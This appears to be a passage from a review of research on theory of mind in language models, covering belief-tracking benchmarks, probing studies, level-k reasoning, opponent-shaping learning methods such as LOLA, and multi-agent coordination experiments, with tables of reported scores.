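Reminding a model of its own answer to the awareness question worked better. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. The reminder added no facts about the story, so the model could already use the belief when prompted with it. But the reminder also signals that the belief matters, which an agent at work would have to notice unaided. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o scored only 42% on judgement.

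In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) studied three small open models to find out whether models are unable to apply beliefs or are able to but don't. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SimpleToM behaviour questions from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding brief retraining of part of the model on a related question and its answer raised accuracy to 69.7%, so most of the gain required no change to the model.

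When the same model saw an answered example in its prompt, its behaviour score rose to 66.0% but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Examples also raised its score for following mental states as they changed from scene to scene, from 19.7% to a still poor 32.6%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that part of the gap comes from unused ability, and leave open whether the rest is a real limit.

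The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% on SimpleToM's judgement questions when Gu and colleagues tested it, but 26.2% when Saxena and colleagues did. A difference this large between two testing procedures is a reason to distrust small differences between models.

### Describing a partner and adapting to it

In SimpleToM, a model only has to predict what somebody else will do, but an agent in a group also has to choose its own action. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) uses "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict another agent's behaviour and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt to that agent. It measures functional theory of mind by regret, the reward the best possible response would have earned minus the reward the agent earned.

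The simplest test is a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always plays paper scores 1 per round. A player who chooses at random averages 0, a regret of 1 per round.

Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted, its regret would have been about 0.05. Its actual regret was 0.97, hardly better than random play. A basic learning program that keeps a table of past moves and rewards had a regret of 0.08.

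Riemer and colleagues told a later model, Llama-3 70B, exactly what its opponent was about to play, but its regret was still 0.24. Adding an instruction to maximise its reward lowered this to 0.15. Long records of past rounds seemed to contribute to the regret.

Playing each move a third of the time can be defended as the correct strategy in game theory, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept this for closed systems in which every agent is an AI, but reply that an agent playing this way against a person or a weak player gives up easy gains. They may concede too much even for closed systems, because they assume that AI agents play well, and many of the agents in their own games did not.

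DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, reversed the pattern. Its regret against the one-move opponents was only 0.07, although it predicted just 64% of their moves correctly when asked. Against tit-for-tat opponents, which respond to the other player's last move, its regret rose to 0.91. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicted 89% of a tit-for-tat partner's moves but still scored 4.8 points per round less than the best response would have, while the learning program fell short by 0.25. Evidently, either prediction or adaptation can be good when the other is poor. All the models tested were open models from early 2025 or before.

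*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models as agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. A team might have to put an object on a table that only one member can identify. After each run, the researchers also asked the agents what their partners knew.

On the harder half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues compare this 0% with an average of 45% on the questions about partners' knowledge, but the two figures are based on different standards. Averaged over single attempts, the seven models completed about 5% of the hard tasks, still far below the 45%.

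The gap depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. The researchers produced both the hard set and the standard set by giving example tasks to a task generator. Current models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. On the standard set, the averages across the seven models were almost equal, at about 19% for both action and belief questions (counting incomplete runs as failures, as the researchers did). Gemini-Pro completed 39% of those tasks but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. The hard set shows that agents sometimes know what their partners know and still fail to act on it, but it doesn't show how common this is.

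Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the private information, so the agents could do the physical work. They judged that 37 of 40 sampled failures came from poor handling of who knew what. In one failure, the only agent that knew which table was the target first messaged a teammate it could not reach, then sent the reachable teammate an irrelevant fact.

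### Looking inside the models

Researchers have also looked for beliefs in a model's internal activity. As a language model processes a story, it turns each word into long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that researchers fit to predict something about the story, such as whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket. If the probe also works on new stories, the numbers contain that information in an accessible form.

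Nguyen reports that two groups, Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues, have recovered characters' beliefs in this way. They also changed the numbers in the direction the probe had found, a technique called steering, which significantly altered the models' answers to false-belief questions. Probes were more accurate on larger models, but even Pythia-70m, a tiny model, accurately represented the all-knowing narrator's view of the story. A probe that recovers what is true in the story is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, and the informative cases are those where a character's belief differs from the truth.

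A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with the belief, such as whether Sally was in the room. Steering is better evidence because it changes the model's answers, but so far those have been answers to questions about stories. The gap between what models state about others' beliefs and how they act gives some reason to doubt that the same representation guides an agent when it picks a message or a move.

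You and colleagues used a different intervention to find out why models get nested questions wrong. They blocked two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from drawing on particular paragraphs of a story. When a model had been answering correctly, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of more than 100,000. Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question. Asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, the model might give what Amy thinks Ben thinks. In those cases, the models had usually relied most on the paragraph that settled the shorter question, which was evidence for the wrong perspective.

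A theory of mind should also be consistent, as inverse planning is, so that an observer who infers a belief from an action would also expect that action from someone with that belief. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested this without requiring the model's theory to resemble a human one. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and the actions it predicted were often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred. The result concerns one older model, but the method would detect a model that answers familiar questions correctly without any stable account of how beliefs lead to actions.

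### Objections to the tests

The test, or something very like it, may have been in a model's training data. Writing new stories, as Kosinski did, prevents a model from repeating a stored answer, but a familiar plot may still help it. Gu and colleagues found some sign of this in three of the models they examined. These judged behaviour better in stories about misleading containers, which resemble a classic psychology test, than in most other everyday settings. EnactToM's generator can keep producing new tasks, which makes memorising them less useful but also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare.

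A related worry is that models can answer correctly by using shortcuts. *ToMBench* (2024) compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. You and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid the shortcuts they knew of and added control questions that a shortcut would solve, but one shortcut may remain. The events behind each question run backwards in time, so the answer to the deepest question lies near the start of the story, and a model that names an early location has a good chance of being right. They suggest this as a reason why GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at order 5 than at order 4.

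Riemer and colleagues object to the story format. People who can predict someone's behaviour usually take it into account when they act, so psychologists can learn a lot by asking them questions. Language models don't reliably carry one answer over to the next task, so it isn't safe to infer from their answers how they will act. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough when a model only advises a person who makes the decision. Tests closer to real interaction are also hard to interpret, because an agent in a simulated house can fail through bad planning even when its model of its partners is sound.

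### From single scores to groups

A high score on belief questions does not reliably predict how well an agent will work with others. On EnactToM's hard tasks, Gemini-Pro had the highest score on belief questions, 63%, but completed only 7% of the tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 37% and completed 8%. A low score is more informative when an agent must work out what its partner has missed, because an agent that gets this wrong has no sound basis for deciding whom to tell.

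*ToMAS* (2026) attributes only some breakdowns between agents to poor reasoning about what a partner knows, and warns that others may come from badly designed protocols or misused tools. It also cites evidence that capable models can coordinate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping, which points to a lack of cooperation. Story tests do not measure willingness to help. They also ask only about a few named characters whose beliefs follow from the plot, so they do not measure how well an agent can estimate what a whole group privately thinks.

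Judging by these scores, adding more copies of a model won't necessarily correct its mistakes. GPT-5 answered 40% of SimpleToM's judgement questions correctly. If nine copies all gave the same answers, a majority vote would also be right 40% of the time. If each copy instead had an independent 40% chance of answering each question correctly, the majority would be right only about 27% of the time.

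## How predictions become decisions when both sides are predicting

An agent that has predicted its partner's move still has to choose its own. When the partner is predicting too, the best choice depends on how far the partner's reasoning goes. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, build each order of theory of mind on the one below it. An order 0 agent picks the action that looks best in the current situation and treats its partner as part of that situation. An agent of any higher order *k* takes two steps:

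1. It predicts the move that an order *k* − 1 agent would make in its partner's place.
2. It chooses the best response to that move.

To predict an order 1 partner, an order 2 agent must first work out what that partner would expect from an order 0 agent. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2 because higher orders are demanding and people rarely seem to use them.

Under this rule, an agent is always certain that its partner reasons exactly one step less than it does, so two agents of the same order are wrong about each other. Mu and colleagues compare them to two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side.

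### A game that rewards being different

In the simplest test, two agents choose between A and B at the same moment, without communicating. Each scores 5 points if the choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both have just chosen A. An order 0 agent sees that its partner chose A, so it switches to B. An order 1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order 2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

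Two order 1 agents will both stay on A and keep clashing. Two order 0 agents will both switch to B, then both switch back. But an order 0 agent and an order 1 agent separate at once, because the order 0 agent switches to B while the order 1 agent stays on A. After that, neither has a reason to move.

Mu and colleagues ran this game with agents built on Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, and fixed each agent's order in advance. Each game started from a clash and lasted 15 rounds, for a maximum score of 75. The agents saw only their partner's last move in one version, and how often their partner had chosen each option so far in the other.

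The agents also played three games in which a lower time is better. In two navigation games, they had 30 steps to reach separate targets on a small grid without blocking each other. In Overcooked, they had 100 steps to cook and deliver onion soup in a shared kitchen. A failed run counted as the full time limit. The table gives averages over 30 runs for each pairing, or 60 where the agents had different orders and played in both positions.

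| Orders | Points, last move seen | Points, counts seen | Steps, navigation 1 | Steps, navigation 2 | Steps, Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50 |

The pairs whose orders differed by one did far better in every task. The benefit came from this difference rather than from more reasoning. Raising one agent from order 0 to order 1 increased the pair's score from 0 to 75, but raising both left it at 0.

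The rule itself predicts the scores of 0 and 75, so they mainly confirm that the language model followed it. The navigation and kitchen results are stronger evidence because they are harder to derive from the rule. Starting from a clash also matters, because agents that chose at random in the first round would differ about half the time and would then usually keep differing, whatever their orders. In this game, mismatched orders stop the agents from recovering from the first clash but don't cause it.

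The two-option game requires one agent with an odd order and one with an even order. An order 2 agent makes the same moves as an order 0 agent, and an order 3 agent would make the same moves as an order 1 agent, so orders 0 and 3 should succeed together although they are three apart. Mu and colleagues conclude that orders should differ by exactly one, but their experiment can't establish this because it stopped at order 2, and up to that point every pair of one odd and one even order differs by one.

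### Estimating how deeply a partner reasons

An agent that doesn't know its partner's order can try to estimate it. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent considers three hypotheses: its partner is of order 0, 1 or 2. Each round, it predicts the partner's move under each hypothesis, chooses one prediction to rely on, and makes the best response to it. After seeing the partner's move, it records which predictions were wrong.

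Mu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a hypothesis. Follow-the-Leader uses the one with the fewest errors. Hedge chooses at random, in proportion to weights that start equal. Each time a hypothesis makes a wrong prediction, Hedge multiplies its weight by 1/*e*, or about 0.37. If the partner switches after the opening clash, the order 1 hypothesis was wrong, so its probability drops from 33% to 16% and the other two rise to 42% each. The agent can't tell those two apart, and doesn't need to, because they predict the same moves in this game.

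When the partner's order was fixed, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners of orders 0 and 2, and 70 with partners of order 1, where it lost one round while working out the partner's order. Hedge averaged between 70 and 73.

When the partner was also adaptive, the results were very different. Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0. If ties between hypotheses go to the lowest order, as the other scores suggest, the agents get stuck in a cycle. After the opening clash, each agent takes the other for order 0, expects it to switch, and stays. Each then sees that the other stayed, takes it for order 1, expects it to stay again, and switches. They clash on B, which leaves all three hypotheses with one error each, so both agents go back to assuming order 0 and the cycle repeats. Every prediction they make is wrong, although any single hypothesis would have been right about half the time.

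Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points. Because they choose hypotheses at random, they soon rely on different ones and make different moves. After that, all three hypotheses predict that the partner will repeat its move, so the agents keep making different moves. Random choice lowered scores by a few points against fixed partners, but it kept two identical agents from endlessly revising their models in step. In the navigation games, pairs of Hedge agents needed about 8 and 9 steps, compared with 21 and 27 for Follow-the-Leader pairs. In Overcooked, both kinds of pair took about 51 steps.

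Over *T* rounds with *N* hypotheses, Hedge is also guaranteed to make at most on the order of √(*T* log *N*) more errors than the best single hypothesis. This guarantee applies to prediction and does not ensure that two learners will coordinate.

The agent can estimate its partner's order only when partners of different orders would act differently. In an Overcooked run that Mu and colleagues describe, the agent learned nothing about its partner's order in the first four steps because the two agents' moves did not affect each other. At the fifth step, both headed for the pot. An order 0 partner tried to take the same square, while an order 1 partner waited.

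The estimate doesn't necessarily describe how the partner thinks, either. When the Follow-the-Leader agent played Overcooked with a simple planning program that has no theory of mind of any order, it gave order 0 an average weight of 0.93 and order 2 a weight of 0.05.

Mu and colleagues also tested when a mismatch stops affecting scores. They added a third option to the game, so two of the three choices avoided a clash, and made the language model's output more random. When agents saw only the last move, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66. Orders 0 and 1 still did best, at about 74, but orders 1 and 2 scored only 47 in one arrangement of the players and 61 in the other. Guessing would score 50. The two changes removed most of the advantage of matching, but because the researchers made them together, the results don't show which was responsible.

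### Guessing what a crowd will guess

In a larger group, an agent has to predict a mixture of people or programs that reason to different depths. The standard example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should guess above 67, since the average can't exceed 100. If everyone sees this, nobody should guess above 45, and so on down to 0. Zero is the only equilibrium, meaning the only guess that nobody would want to change if everyone else made it too.

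Suppose players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned fully about everyone else, they would all choose 0. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that group averages are typically between 20 and 35, and approach 0 only when the same group plays repeatedly. Someone who reasons all the way to 0 will therefore usually lose.

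One explanation is level-*k* reasoning, which applies the rule for two agents to a whole group. Each player above level 0 assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below them. Level 0 players guess at random and average 50. Level 1 players expect that average and guess two-thirds of it, or 33. Level 2 players expect everyone else to guess 33, so they guess 22.

In Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model, a player who reasons *k* steps expects the others to be spread over steps 0 to *k* − 1. The true proportions follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players who reason *k* steps is

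*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) τᵏ / *k*!

Here τ is the average number of steps of reasoning that players take. Each player knows the relative proportions of players who take fewer steps than he does, but wrongly believes that nobody else takes as many. With τ = 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. He therefore predicts an average guess of 40 and guesses 27.

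The table compares the two models for a large group with τ = 1.5. The last row is two-thirds of the average guess each model produces.

| Steps of reasoning | Level-*k* guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |
| Winning number | 20.2 | 22.3 |

In the level-*k* group, two-step players come closest. Five-step players miss by slightly more than one-step players do, because they respond correctly to a group of four-step players when few players in the group think four steps. In the cognitive hierarchy group, extra steps never hurt, because each one makes a player's beliefs about the group more accurate. Thinking further than the others therefore hurts only players who believe the others have thought nearly as far as they have.

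The right depth varies from group to group. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of results, with a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.3. The estimate was 1.6 for a group of American high-school students, whose guesses averaged 32.5, and 3.7 for game theorists, whose guesses averaged 19.1. A guess of 22 would have been very close to the students' target of 21.7 but far above the game theorists' target of 12.7. Camerer and colleagues also note that asking players what they expect from others sometimes makes those players reason further.

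A mixture of depths can help a group whose members need to spread out. Suppose many firms are deciding at once whether to enter a market that has room for 40% of them. A firm that enters earns 1 if at most 40% enter and 0 otherwise, and a firm that stays out earns 0.5. Zero-step firms enter half the time. One-step firms expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out. With τ = 1.5, two-step firms expect only 20% to enter, so they enter. Three-step firms expect 45% and stay out, and the few that reason further make smaller corrections. About 41% enter in the end.

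This is only slightly above 40%, but the excess would leave every entrant with nothing. In experiments, too, entry follows demand closely even though the players can't communicate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that it "looks like magic". If every firm reasoned one step, none would enter. The two order 1 agents have the same problem on a smaller scale.

When everyone must do the same thing, shallow reasoning does more harm as the group grows. In the stag hunt, each player chooses between a joint project and a safe option. Joining the project gives a player a payoff of 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise. The safe option always gives *x*, which is less than 1.

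A one-step player believes that the others choose at random. With one partner, he expects the project to succeed half the time and joins if *x* is below 0.5. With two partners, he expects it to succeed a quarter of the time, so he joins only if *x* is below 0.25. In the model, players who reason further make the same choice. For values of *x* between 0.25 and 0.5, the predicted share who join therefore falls from 89% in pairs to 11% in groups of three. In experiments, larger groups also settle on the worse outcome more often. By the same calculation, a one-step player among ten would join only if *x* were below 1/512. The project can therefore fail even though all ten would be better off if everyone joined.

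### Agents that shape each other's learning

The agents described so far predict each other's next move. Agents that learn from experience can also predict how their own actions will change what the others learn. The best-known method for this is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). The paper of the same name (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested it mainly on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3.

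A learning agent's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes its parameters in the direction that raises its own expected reward fastest, assuming the other agent's parameters stay fixed. This direction is the gradient, written ∇₁*V*₁ for agent 1.

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner about to take one step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂*V*₂. It tries to raise the reward it will get after that step, *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). This gives the update

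change in θ₁ = δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

where δ and η are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. The first term is naive learning. In the second, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how changes in agent 2 would affect agent 1's reward, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how changes in agent 1 would redirect agent 2's learning. Together they move agent 1 towards behaviour that will teach agent 2 something useful to agent 1.

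If agent 2 is learning against a partner that always defects, it loses 3 points a round by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it learns to defect. Now suppose its partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying agent 2's last move. Agent 2 soon loses 2 points a round if it always defects, but only 1 if it always cooperates, so over a long game it does better to cooperate. A LOLA agent can learn to play tit-for-tat because its update accounts for how its own strategy affects what the other agent learns.

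In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up losing an average of 1.98 points per round, close to the loss from constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents lost 1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent lost 1.28 against a naive learner, which lost 1.54. Switching from naive learning to LOLA reduced an agent's losses whichever method the other agent used.

These LOLA agents could read each other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried a harder game, in which a red and a blue agent each earn a point for any coin they collect, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them from behaviour.

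When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. This did no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each lost only 1.04 points per round in one comparison. Foerster and colleagues then replaced one of them with a second-order LOLA agent, which correctly assumed that its partner was using LOLA. This more accurate model made the result slightly worse for both, with the second-order agent losing 1.17 points per round and its partner losing 1.14.

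In other games, the mutual mistake is costly. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, imagine a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways and push with forces *x* and *y*. Each wants the forces to cancel out but would also like to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to make as small as possible, are

*L*₁ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and *L*₂ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*.

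Naive learners can settle wherever *x* + *y* = 1. If each pushes with a force of ½, for example, both losses are 0. A LOLA rider predicts that if it pushes harder, the other will learn to ease off. When both riders predict this, both push harder and neither eases off. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle where *x* + *y* = 4/3. Their average loss is then 4/9, worse than if they had ignored each other's learning. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

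### Repairing the assumption

An older method, LookAhead, also predicts the other agent's next learning step but doesn't try to influence it. It avoids the tandem problem, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma its agents mostly defect. Letcher and colleagues' Stable Opponent Shaping combines the two methods by adding LOLA's shaping term, multiplied by a number *p* between 0 and 1, to LookAhead's update. The algorithm lowers *p* when the shaping term would oppose LookAhead's update too strongly, and lowers it towards 0 near a point where naive learners would settle.

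Letcher and colleagues proved that agents that start near a stable settling point of this kind converge to it if their learning steps are small enough. In their experiments, the method matched LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma and brought the average loss in the tandem game back to 0. But its agents still assume that the other is a naive learner, and are only more cautious about acting on that assumption.

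The more direct fix is to make the assumption true by modeling the other agent as a LOLA agent, or as one that models LOLA agents, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that this sequence may never converge. In the tandem game, with a learning rate of 1 and both riders starting from rest, a naive learner would raise its force by 2, a LOLA agent by 6, a second-order agent by 14 and a third-order agent by 30, so each order more than doubles the previous step.

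Their own method, Consistent LOLA, looks for a pair of learning rules that are correct about each other. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the changes that the two agents make, and α is the learning rate, the rules must satisfy

*f*₁ = −α∇₁*L*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + *f*₂) and *f*₂ = −α∇₂*L*₂(θ₁ + *f*₁, θ₂).

Each agent's change is then the LOLA response to the change the other will actually make. Willi and colleagues train neural networks to satisfy both equations as closely as possible, which avoids computing higher orders of LOLA one at a time.

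The trained rules worked at higher learning rates than LOLA did. They were also the only methods tested that consistently reached the fair outcome in a bargaining game. In this game, one player offers to split $10 either five–five or eight–two in its own favour, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained rules came close to the best joint payoff at a high learning rate but defected at a low one, as did all the other methods.

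LOLA's false picture of the other agent can't fully explain its arrogance, as Willi and colleagues proved. Researchers had suspected that it was the cause, but in the tandem game, two agents can be entirely consistent about each other and still move away from every point where naive learners would settle. The cause may be another false assumption, which Letcher and colleagues had already pointed out. Shaping assumes that the other agent's next step responds to the change the first agent is making now, but the other agent can't see that change until afterwards. Consistent LOLA, which Willi and colleagues developed only for two players, keeps this assumption and also requires access to the other agent's parameters and payoffs.

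Later methods assume less about how the other agent learns. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, whereas Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022) learns by trial and error how its actions affect the other agent's learning over a longer period. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes this as separating playing the game from influencing the opponent. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trains agents on long records of past play, which contain traces of how the other agents have been learning. Its method accounts for the other agents learning from noisy trials, and its agents learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas.

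A method called Advantage Alignment extends shaping to larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its central formula, which Duque and colleagues derived in 2025. An action's advantage, *A*, is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average action would. At time *t*, agent *i* learns from the adjusted advantage

*A*ᵢ(*t*) + βγ Σⱼ [Σₖ γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*ᵢ(*k*)] *A*ⱼ(*t*)

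where *j* runs over the other agents, *k* runs over earlier times, β sets the strength of shaping and γ discounts the more distant past. The bracket adds up how well things have gone for agent *i* so far. If they have gone well, the agent favours actions that also benefit the others, and if they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt them. The result resembles tit-for-tat, except that the bracket is the same for every *j*. In a group of ten, an agent that one neighbour has harmed would, by this formula, turn against all nine.

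## When modelling teammates helps a group and when it hurts

A team whose members model each other may do better because their models are good, or only because the instruction to build those models made the agents think longer or take notes. Telling these explanations apart requires running the same team on the same task with and without the modelling, and keeping everything else equal. Few experiments include this comparison, and the gains are smaller in those that come closest.

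### Notes about the world and notes about minds

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison using a text game in which three agents search five connected rooms for five bombs and defuse them. Defusing a bomb takes one to three cuts in the right order, each with a cutter of the right colour, and each agent carries only two of the three colours. An agent sees its own room, its teammates' locations and their messages, but learns what its teammates have found only if they tell it. The team has 30 rounds to earn up to 90 points.

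Teams of GPT-4 agents earned all 90 points in the game but needed 28.3 rounds on average. When each agent kept a written "belief state" and updated it every round, the teams needed 12.3. A reinforcement-learning system trained on the game for 45 million steps took 11 rounds, and a central planner with full information took 6. The researchers also stopped the agents during play to ask whether a teammate knew, for example, what was in a certain room. Accuracy on these questions rose from 60% to 80% with the belief state.

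The record listed how the rooms connected, what the agent knew about each bomb, and where its teammates were and which cutters they had. It did not model the teammates' minds, though Li and colleagues mention adding the teammates' own knowledge as a future step. Without the record, an agent remembered only the rules and the last two rounds, so the record probably helped mainly by improving the agent's memory. The share of outputs that were legal moves rose from 72% to 86%, which fits this explanation. Each condition had only three trials, but the gain is probably real because the saving of 16 rounds is large compared with the spread between trials. It is still weak evidence that modelling teammates helps.

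*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It uses 160 workplace scenarios for three to five agents. In one, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the personnel officer must not reveal that a certain employee is on protected leave. Each agent has some private facts and knows which it may announce to everyone, which it may send only by direct message, and which it must keep secret. It also has a guide to which role knows about which topic, but must work out for itself what to ask. All the agents in a conversation run on the same model.

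The researchers compared four prompts. The basic prompt only states the task. The privacy checklist makes the agent reason about its progress, what to share, which channel to use and what might leak before it sends each message, without modelling anyone else. The coach is a separate call to the same model before each turn to analyse what the others know, what they want and what they think about the agent. The belief record keeps similar information from turn to turn and updates it as messages arrive.

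GPT-5.2 then judged whether agents shared the right facts, asked the right people, got what they needed quickly and avoided serious leaks. The overall information-management score is the geometric mean of these four results, so one very bad result greatly lowers it. The table gives the score as a percentage.

| Model | Basic prompt | Privacy checklist | Coach | Belief record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
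| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 39.7 | 38.0 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 37.9 | 44.6 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.6 | 27.2 | 29.8 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.9 | 28.1 | 28.9 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 52.6 | 59.2 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In their abstract, YS and colleagues report that the coach cut GPT-4o's critical privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.2% and raised its overall score from 15% to 40%. Their results table has slightly different violation rates, 9.2% and 1.9%, and an overall score of 32% with the coach. The 40% score in the table is for the belief record, which cut violations to 2.7%.

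The privacy checklist is a fairer baseline than the basic prompt. It raised GPT-4o's score by 12 points, nearly three quarters of the coach's gain, without modelling the other agents. The belief record scored 13 points higher than the checklist. With GPT-5, the best modelling prompt scored only 3 points higher than the checklist, and the checklist had the lowest violation rate, at 3.8%, compared with 5.5% for the coach and 7.6% for the belief record.

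Across all six models, the belief record beat the checklist in 61% of scenarios. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of modelling teammates. The coach and the belief record both use an extra model call every turn, and the record also tracks which facts the agent has shared and which it still needs, so it is partly a memory aid, like the one in the bomb game.

Modelling their teammates did little to improve the agents' questions. No model or prompt scored above 32% on asking the right person the right thing. Agents exchanged most of their information in the first four rounds and then repeated themselves. The belief record did reduce the share of conversations in which nobody learned anything they needed, from 15.5% to 4.7%. These conversations score close to zero overall, so part of the improvement in overall score came from having fewer of them.

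### Better coordination without more success

Thinking about teammates can also change how a group behaves without making it succeed more often. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked ten agents to each name a whole number so that their total would match a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and they didn't know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

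Suppose the target is 57. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then move to 6, the total is 60, which is too high. They can go back and forth forever. They succeed only when they guess different numbers, for example when three stay at 5 and seven move to 6.

One set of groups received only the rules. In a second set, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. In a third, the agents had personas and were told to think about what the other agents might do. Comparing the third set with the second isolates the effect of that instruction. With GPT-4.1 and 200 groups in each set, success rates did not differ significantly. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups in each set.

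| Model | Rules only | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The instruction to think about others had no clear benefit for any model compared with personas alone. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2 points, which could easily be chance. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 lost about 9 and 13 points, which is at the edge of statistical significance. Personas evidently helped Gemini and Qwen3, and the instruction may have undone much of that help for Qwen3. Riedl observes that the stronger models did better with personas, with or without the instruction, than with the rules alone, while the small Llama model mostly failed. Given the comparison with personas alone, this is not clear evidence that thinking about others helps strong models more than weak ones.

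The instruction did change how the GPT-4.1 agents worked together. Riedl measured how much information the current guesses of three agents give about the whole group's error in the next round. The amount was almost zero in the first two sets of groups but clearly above zero in the third. More groups in the third set also had agents with stable, distinct habits, such as always guessing high.

He then separated synergy (information that two agents' guesses carry only in combination) from redundancy (information that either guess carries alone). Groups with more of both succeeded more often, though neither predicted success by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this to illustrate that coordination requires a balance between integration and differentiation.

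The link to success is uncertain, though. Riedl estimates that the instruction raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the confidence interval reaches zero. Whether the instruction increased synergy depends on the test. On his main test, 18% of groups with the instruction showed significant synergy, compared with 44% of those with personas alone. Against a stricter baseline, only groups with the instruction showed any.

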